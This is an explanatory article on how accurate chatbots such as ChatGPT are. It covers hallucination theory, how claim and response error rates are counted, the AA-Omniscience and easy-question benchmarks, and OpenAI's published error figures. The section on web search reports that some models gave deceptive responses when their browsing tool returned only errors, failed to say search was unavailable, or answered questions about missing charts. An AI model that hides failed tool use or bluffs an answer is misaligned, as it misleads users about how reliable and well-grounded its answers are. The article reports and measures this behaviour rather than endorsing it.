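# How accurate chatbots such as ChatGPT are, and how far to trust what they say

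## How chatbots produce answers and how their errors are counted

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They answer most factual questions correctly, but they also state some falsehoods, usually in the same fluent and confident prose, so tone is a poor guide to accuracy. They have no single error rate, because the same answer can have an error rate of 10% or 100%, depending on what the tester counts.

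OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In the United States, 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 20% use them for medical advice, according to a February survey covered in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

### From predicting text to answering questions

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, which consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate which token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) probably comes next. Developers set the weights by running the model through enormous quantities of text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close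 to random. The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After millions of sentences, the model gives a high probability to "right" and smaller ones to "around" and "back". To write, it picks one of the likely tokens with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers.

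A text predictor answers a question when the preceding text calls for an answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named…". Text that starts this way usually goes on to name Kate Winslet, so the model can predict the correct name without looking it up. OpenAI says the model keeps only the adjusted weights and no copies of its training text, though the company also removes duplicates from that text to lower the risk that the model will repeat it.

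The same process also produces false statements. Training text isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so pretraining fits the model to what people tend to write. This works very well for things that follow a pattern, such as spelling and closing brackets, which large models rarely get wrong. Other facts follow no pattern, just as nobody could work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many photographs they had studied. A model asked for an obscure birthday is in much the same position, but it can easily produce a date because its training text contained many birthdays.

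That OpenAI page accompanies a research paper that sets out the argument mathematically. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares producing valid statements with sorting given statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that can produce statements can also be used to sort them, by labelling as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. A model that makes mistakes in sorting will therefore also produce false statements, at a rate at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate can be estimated by counting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things that appear only once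 in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. For someone whose birthday the text never gave, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often.

This bound applies to models whose probabilities match real frequencies. Researchers call this property calibration, and pretraining tends to produce it. A finished chatbot still doesn't have to make things up, because it can answer "I don't know", which testers call an abstention.

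After pretraining alone, a model just continues text, so it might respond to a question by writing five more questions. A further stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. OpenAI says the aim is to align the model with human values and preferences and make it useful and safe. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same request, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Kalai and colleagues say post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories picked up from the training text. But it also has drawbacks. The probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward, and the tests that developers train towards mostly reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

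A chatbot answering from memory relies on what training left in its weights, which contain nothing about events after the end of the training data (the knowledge cutoff). Web search fills this gap by giving the model more text to continue from. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query such as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and sends it to a search provider. After receiving the results, it may send narrower queries, such as one that names a particular drug candidate and a conference. It then writes an answer with the retrieved text in its input and attaches links.

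A chatbot that searches the web still writes its answer by prediction. The pages it finds strongly influence the answer, but a sentence can still differ from the page it links to. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. Search also can't fix some mistakes, such as those caused by how the model processes text. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model processes the word in chunks, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

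### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, which some researchers prefer to call a confabulation, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model invented a different title. ChatGPT gave the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek's model gave Harvard and 2005, and Meta's Llama gave MIT and 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001 and is titled *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. All three invented titles sound like something a machine-learning student might have written. Those models are old now, but the example shows that hallucinations are hard to spot because they can be specific and plausible, with no visible sign that they are false.

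The definition covers any false statement, whatever its cause. The causes still matter, because they call for different remedies and because auditors often count them separately. One cause is outdated training data. A chatbot without search may name a minister who left office after its training data ended. Turning on search usually fixes this, provided the search finds a recent page.

A claim can be true even if its sourcing is faulty. An answer may give no source, or link to a real page that doesn't support the claim. An invented source is worse, and is itself a hallucination. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* includes fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the errors users should expect. An auditor who requires a supporting source for every claim will fail some answers that would pass a check of the facts alone.

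A model can also misstate a document it has been given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. Researchers call an error that contradicts the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination, and they call an answer faithful if it sticks to that text. A faithful summary can still be false if it copies a mistake from the article. Adding a correct fact from elsewhere makes a summary unfaithful, even though the fact is true.

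False claims that chatbots repeat from the web are the hardest errors to classify. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, notes that models learn from inaccurate and fictional statements in their training data and have no explicit way to tell them from true ones. Web search can introduce more false claims. Some researchers reserve "hallucination" for output with no basis in the training data or the supplied text, so they wouldn't count a hoax that the model repeats faithfully. The broader definition, which counts both, suits the question of trust better because the reader ends up believing something false either way.

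The definition of hallucination directly shapes what a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes. RAGTruth's annotations, for example, mark word by word where an answer departs from the documents supplied with the question. HalluLens includes questions about things that do not exist. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and both results would be called a hallucination rate.

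### What goes into an error rate

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Marie Curie was and gets this invented answer, with its claims numbered:

> Marie Curie came from Warsaw (1). She studied at the Sorbonne (2). She married Pierre Curie (3) in 1895 (4). Together they discovered polonium (5) and radium (6). She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics (7) and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (8). Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize (9). Marie Curie died in 1932 (10).

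Nine of the claims are right, but the last is wrong because she died in 1934. The claim error rate, the share of single claims that are wrong, is 1 in 10, or 10%. The response error rate, the share of whole answers with at least one wrong claim, is 1 in 1, or 100%. Both figures are correct, but the claim error rate depends on what the tester counts as one claim. If the tester counts each Nobel Prize and its year separately, there are twelve claims and the rate drops to about 8%.

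The response error rate depends on the claim error rate and on how many claims each answer makes. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a claim error rate of 1%, about 10% of ten-claim answers and about 40% of fifty-claim answers contain an error. If errors cluster in the same answers, the response error rate is lower than the formula gives. A developer can therefore lower the response error rate by shortening answers, without making individual claims more accurate. Kalai and colleagues treat an answer with one or more falsehoods as an error, but add that it would be natural to count degrees of error in long answers. Neither rate reflects how much a mistake matters, so a death date off by two years counts the same as a drug dose off by a factor of ten.

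The choice of questions can change the result even more than the unit does. Developers like hard tests, because a test that every model passes can't rank them, and hard tests rely heavily on obscure facts that appear once in the training text or not at all. A 40% error rate on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how likely a chatbot is to get Einstein's birthday wrong, and a low error rate on everyday questions doesn't mean it will get the date in a local obituary right.

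Test results also depend on which version of the product the tester used, including whether the model was free or paid and whether search was on. Search usually lowers ChatGPT's error rate. When GPT-6 was reaching paying subscribers in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free accounts. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes Luna as the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users are on the free plan, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land, which also found that ChatGPT ran fewer web searches by default after switching to an earlier model, GPT-5.3. A test of the best paid model with search on may therefore cover a different product from the one most users have. Results also go out of date quickly. Luna became the free default in August 2026, and by late November MacRumors (2026) was reporting that GPT-6.2 Sol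 had arrived in ChatGPT's chat tab.

Human experts are slow and expensive, so many testers use another language model to grade the chatbot's answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, four relied on language models for at least some of the grading, and they warn that such graders may occasionally mark a wrong answer as correct when the chatbot is bluffing. Graders can also mark correct claims as wrong, which becomes more of a problem as chatbots improve. If 20% of claims are really wrong, a grader that misses 10% of wrong claims and flags 5% of correct ones will report an error rate of 22%, which is close enough. If only 2% are wrong, the same grader will report almost 7%, and most of the claims it flags will be correct.

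The last big choice in counting errors is how to treat abstentions, where the model declines to answer. OpenAI published results for two of its small 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with a single right answer. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them by division.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
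| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Ranking models by right answers alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, because it counts "I don't know" as a failure. Ranking them by wrong answers puts o4-mini well behind, since it gave almost three times as many as the more cautious model. A low error count isn't enough either, because a chatbot that declined every question would make no errors but be useless. For someone who already has an answer from a chatbot, the relevant figure is the share of answered questions that were wrong. When the more cautious model did answer these questions, it was still wrong more often than right.

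## Hard factual questions answered from memory

A chatbot that can search the web may look up an obscure fact, so testing what the model itself has learned means switching search off. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, does this in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 hard questions. The top-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of them right. When it commits to an answer, it is right about 87% of the time. Its "hallucination rate" is about 57%, meaning that when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about 57% of the time instead of declining to answer.

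### The questions and the scoring

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people already use language models a lot and where precise facts matter. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Another asks which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. A specialist might know either answer offhand, but most people would have to look it up.

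An AI agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. The testers also checked that the questions were hard by trying them on models from many companies. Selecting hard questions this way can make models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% sure, as it should be. If the testers then remove the questions that most models get right, its accuracy on the rest will probably drop below 80%, even though the model hasn't changed.

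The model takes the test without search or other tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, v1.1 dropped the 600 questions the company had published and those that had become too easy for current models, repaired faulty questions, and added new ones. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original because the questions changed, so scores on the two versions can't be compared directly.

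The benchmark yields three main figures. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy and net score are calculated over all the questions. The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a very accurate model can still have a high rate. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero.

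### How often the best models are wrong

In the December 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model got 12% wrong and declined or got partly right the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get fully right, is therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Of the answers that were plainly right or wrong, 79 / (79 + 12), or about 87%, were right. Rounding barely changes this figure, but it would be somewhat lower if partly correct answers counted as failures.

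Fable 5.2 could have reached its 57% hallucination rate without bluffing. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 91 of 100 questions, with 87% confidence in each answer, and declined the other nine would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, as Fable 5.2 did per hundred questions. The formula counts all 12 mistakes as cases where the model should have declined, but the model had good reason to answer each question and could not have identified those 12 in advance.

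Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This means that they gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions they failed to get right, not that 4% of all their answers were wrong. The number of wrong answers therefore also depends on their accuracy. The third-highest net score on the list is 64, for Fable 5.2 at a lower effort setting, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't have scored more than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy must then be about 65% or less. The table shows the results per hundred questions at 65% accuracy and at 40%.

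| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65% accurate | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 65 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Declined or partly right | 9 | 33.6 | 57.6 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% | 4% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 87% | 98% | 94% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's answers are more reliable than Fable 5.2's at any accuracy above about 21%. The tradeoff is that it leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer.

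As with SimpleQA, the last row matters most to someone who already has an answer. Someone choosing between chatbots also needs to know how many questions each one will answer at all. The hallucination rate is less useful to either, because it gives the chance of a false answer on a question the model won't get right, and a user can't usually tell in advance which questions those are.

The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. When Google's earlier Gemini 3 Flash recorded a rate of 91%, Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* had to explain that this was not the share of its answers that were wrong, and that the model also had the highest accuracy of any tested so far. A low rate is not necessarily a sign of a good model either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. If a model like that answered only 5% of the questions correctly, it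 would answer 8% of the remaining 95% wrongly, which is 7.6% of all the questions, so most of the answers it gave would be false.

The best models have become much more accurate in a year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score (the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong), at 4.8. It was right on 36% of the questions and wrong on about 31%, so only about 54% of the answers it gave were right. OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort was right on 39% and wrong on about 49%. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a net score of 44, both on the original questions. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% accuracy after Artificial Analysis had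 removed many of the easier questions.

Google's models changed in a different way, with newer ones declining to answer far more often when they would otherwise be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was 53% accurate, well above its rivals, but *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* highlighted its 88% hallucination rate. A new set of questions is unlikely to explain the drop from 88% to 4%.

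### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, so different answers to the same question are a useful warning that it may be guessing. Some methods for detecting hallucinations rely on this.

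Part of the explanation lies in pretraining. As the account of text prediction above showed, a model fitted to human writing will produce false statements wherever facts follow no pattern. The full inequality shows what it would take to escape this:

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here, err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_sort is the rate of sorting mistakes described earlier. |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of invalid ones, which is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, is how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. If sorting is hard, err can be small only if δ is large. A model that says "I don't know" much more often than people do in writing has a large δ, so it can avoid errors.

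Pretraining keeps δ small, but post-training could make it larger by teaching the model to decline, so Kalai and colleagues need another explanation for why finished chatbots still guess. They blame the way benchmarks are graded. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score and sometimes raises it, however unsure the model is. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a reasonable-looking answer that contains a hallucination. A developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests will therefore tend to produce a model that guesses.

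Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model in advance how many. If a developer wants answers only above a confidence *t*, a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points, and a wrong answer should cost *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *q* of being right then gains on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

by answering. This is zero when *q* equals *t*, positive when *q* is higher and negative when it is lower. With a threshold of 75%, for instance, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points. Some exams for people have used penalties too, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

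In the SimpleQA results given earlier, which model ranks higher depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. On right answers alone, o4-mini beat gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put o4-mini behind. With a full point off for each wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience, o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 − 26 = −4.

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. AA-Omniscience's net score therefore rewards answering at 55% confidence, although models are instructed to answer only if confident, and few people would call 55% confident. A different penalty could also change the ranking. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 65%, the highest it could be, it overtakes Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.3 times the reward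 for a right one. If its accuracy is 40%, the penalty has to be about four times the reward. Fable 5.2 may be the better choice for a pub quiz, while someone checking a legal deadline might prefer the model that declines more often.

### Objections to this account

One criticism concerns what the mathematics counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, which defines a fact as any statement that could appear in the kind of text the model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements directly into valid and invalid ones, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues expect models to err more often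 when trained on real text, which contains plenty of errors. That seems right, and if so, the lower bound still holds. But the bound explains little about falsehoods the model learned well, because it concerns errors on facts the model couldn't learn.

Hallucinations are avoidable in principle, but avoiding them reduces the range of questions a chatbot can answer. Kalai and colleagues make this case against researchers who have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor chatbot. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Gemini 4 also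 loses coverage when it declines so many questions.

Better models will still need to decline some questions, because no model could find the answers. Kalai and colleagues also argue that small models can recognise their limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge whether it has learned enough. The low hallucination rate of the tiny LFM3-1.7B is consistent with this, although a model can also decline often without being good at judging when it should.

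The claim about grading is harder to assess. Accuracy-only benchmarks may well push developers towards guessing, but developers evidently have a lot of room to resist. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 26% for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, even though both companies faced the same public benchmarks. The later fall in Google's rate also shows that a developer can teach its models to decline to answer without waiting for the whole field to change its tests.

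Penalties for wrong answers also work only if the model can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model is told to answer only when its confidence is above 75%. If it is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 90%, it will keep answering and lose points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would also depend on how much harm an error does, which varies with the question and the person asking. They settle for stating a threshold openly, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that a model can adapt to it.

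They also argue that adding a few more hallucination tests won't help much while the main scoreboards still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly changed one of those scoreboards. In its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, AA-Omniscience accuracy now has a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. This rewards declining to answer, but it can also lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of every hundred questions that it now declines, and nothing else changed. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 84%. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 75%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be a larger share of the 16 questions it didn't get right. Its Index score would fall by about 0.4 points, even though it gave more right answers and no more wrong ones.

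### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, which most people can answer in about a minute without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others involve sorting a list, following a sequence of moves or noticing that an event in the question never happened. As in AA-Omniscience, the models had no tools, but most of the questions test perception and reasoning rather than memory.

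On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. People got 91% of the original questions right, after Kelly and colleagues had removed those that too many people missed. The models' figures probably understate their accuracy on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

Models score lower when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each problem, with changes such as different names or a rearranged picture, and ran each version six times. They then calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86% by this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Weaker models' scores fell much further. GPT-6 Luna, one of the smallest models in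 the test, scored 75% on a single try but only 26% by the stricter measure.

If every answer from GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because it answers nearly every question correctly every time and gets a few wrong every time. This limits how much a user can learn by asking again. Three different birthdays from three attempts are a clear sign of guessing, but a model can also repeat the same mistake on every attempt.

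Across all 18 models, about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. On text-only problems, the nine best models were consistently right 83% to 97% of the time. Some of the other errors occurred when a model gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle in which a key condition had been changed.

People can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict these mistakes. The types of question that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had much more trouble than people with counting objects and reading text in pictures.

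Most wrong responses also came without a warning. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to label them, and it found doubt or an alternative answer in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. With Gemini 4 Carbon as the labeller, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. Only about 4% of the wrong responses declined to give any definite answer. The researchers didn't label correct answers this way, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's models hedge more when they are wrong or just hedge more in general.

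## OpenAI's own measurements of factual errors in ChatGPT

AA-Omniscience uses unusually hard questions and allows no web search, so it is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT is wrong in daily use. OpenAI can test its models on real conversations, and it publishes the results in system cards, the testing and safety reports it releases with new models. By its count, GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model from December 2025, got 0.8% of its claims wrong with web search on, and 5.8% of its answers contained a major error. Later models make fewer errors, but OpenAI has changed its prompts and comparisons so often that nobody can work out the total improvement from the published figures.

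### How OpenAI counts errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes three sets of test prompts. The main set represents ChatGPT conversations that involve a lot of facts. The second consists of conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where mistakes could do the most harm. The new model answers each prompt, and a second language model with web access looks for factual errors in the answer. OpenAI then reports the claim error rate and the response error rate, the two measures from the Marie Curie example.

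OpenAI chose prompts that are likely to produce errors and warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT errs in ordinary use. Ordinary use includes plenty of editing and chatting, which involve few facts to get wrong. The warning clearly applies to the flagged and high-stakes sets, but the main set may be a reasonable guide to the error rate for someone who mostly asks ChatGPT factual questions.

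The user-flagged set tends to exaggerate how much new models improve on older ones. It contains conversations that an older model got wrong, and because a model can answer the same question differently each time, even the older model would probably do better on a second try. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from recent versions of the older models, which should remove part of this effect. But if many of the flagged errors came from the model used for comparison, the set still concentrates on that model's known weaknesses.

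### Error rates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used prompts that it called representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The claim rate counted factual errors of any size, but the response rate counted only answers with at least one major error. The figures in the first two rows below come from AIGazine, an AI news site, and those in the last row come from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), an article that cites Mashable's report on OpenAI's documentation.

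| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims wrong, search on | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, search on | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Error rate, search off | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

The last row is presumably also a response rate, since the broadcaster Samaa TV compares GPT-5.2's 10.9% directly with its 5.8% with web access.

With search on, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so GPT-5.2's improvement looks larger when measured against GPT-5.1. *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, the drop in the table is about 21%. In the system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

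The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the launch figures as 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 therefore differ by 0.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the improvement since GPT-5, so small differences between models in these tests don't mean much.

The two rates for GPT-5.2 also give a rough idea of how answer length affects the risk of an error. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with *n* claims would be free of errors with probability 0.992^*n*. For 5.8% of answers to contain an error, this has to equal 0.942, so

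*n* = ln 0.942 / ln 0.992 ≈ 7.4

The figures therefore fit answers of about seven claims each. At the same error rate, about 21% of long overviews with thirty claims each (1 − 0.992^30) would contain at least one error, even though more than 99% of the model's claims would be right.

Seven claims is probably too few for a typical answer, because OpenAI says most responses contain many claims. The calculation also treats every wrong claim as a major error, while the response rate counts only responses with major errors. If only half of the wrong claims were major, the figures would fit answers of about fifteen claims, and a thirty-claim answer would have about an 11% chance of a major error. Errors may also cluster, since a model that misidentifies a person will probably get several facts about them wrong. The same number of errors would then fall in fewer answers, with more in each.

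### How much web search helps

Turning on search cut the error rate by 57% for GPT-5 Thinking, 31% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 with search had a lower error rate than GPT-5.2 without it (7.3% against 10.9%), so at least for these models, having search on mattered more than having the newer version.

OpenAI also used a language model to pick out prompts on five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With search on, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five. This rate is probably per claim rather than per response, since 5.8% of its responses overall contained a major error.

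These benefits depend on the search working. When OpenAI gave its models questions that required browsing but made the browsing tool return only errors, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a deceptive response in 9.1% of cases, barely better than GPT-5.1's 9.4%. Newer models seem to handle this better. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention that search was unavailable, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

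GPT-5.2 did much worse when an image was missing. OpenAI took questions about charts, removed the charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. When the prompt set strict requirements for the output, such as giving only an integer, GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser requirements, it still answered 54% of the time. OpenAI attributes this to the model putting instructions ahead of declining to answer. A request for just a number is therefore safer if it also allows the chatbot to say it can't find one.

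### The 2026 models

Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has mostly reported relative changes in its comparisons. The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model that became ChatGPT's default in the first half of 2026, come from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects companies' claims. The figures for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Factual errors |
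|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer wrong claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer wrong claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Slightly fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Roughly 60% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Over 60% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | The other two sets | Roughly 30% fewer |
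| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Substantially fewer |

The August update affected the most people, because it replaced the model that ChatGPT used for everyday chats. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, the larger model. Free users got Luna, which improved as much as Sol on medical, legal and financial questions but only about half as much on other questions.

Multiplying these results doesn't give a reliable total. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and Sol made 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. Together, these would amount to an 81% reduction (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19) only if OpenAI had used the same prompts, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant both times. But OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, and it warns elsewhere in the August card that its graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally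 shouldn't compare scores across cards. It makes even less sense to apply the 60% cut to GPT-5.2's 5.8%, which comes from a different kind of model answering different prompts.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on the user-flagged prompts, but in August it made roughly 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI had updated Sol in between, but the change in comparison model probably explains much of the difference, since GPT-5.5 Instant is a fast model that does little reasoning and is easier to beat.

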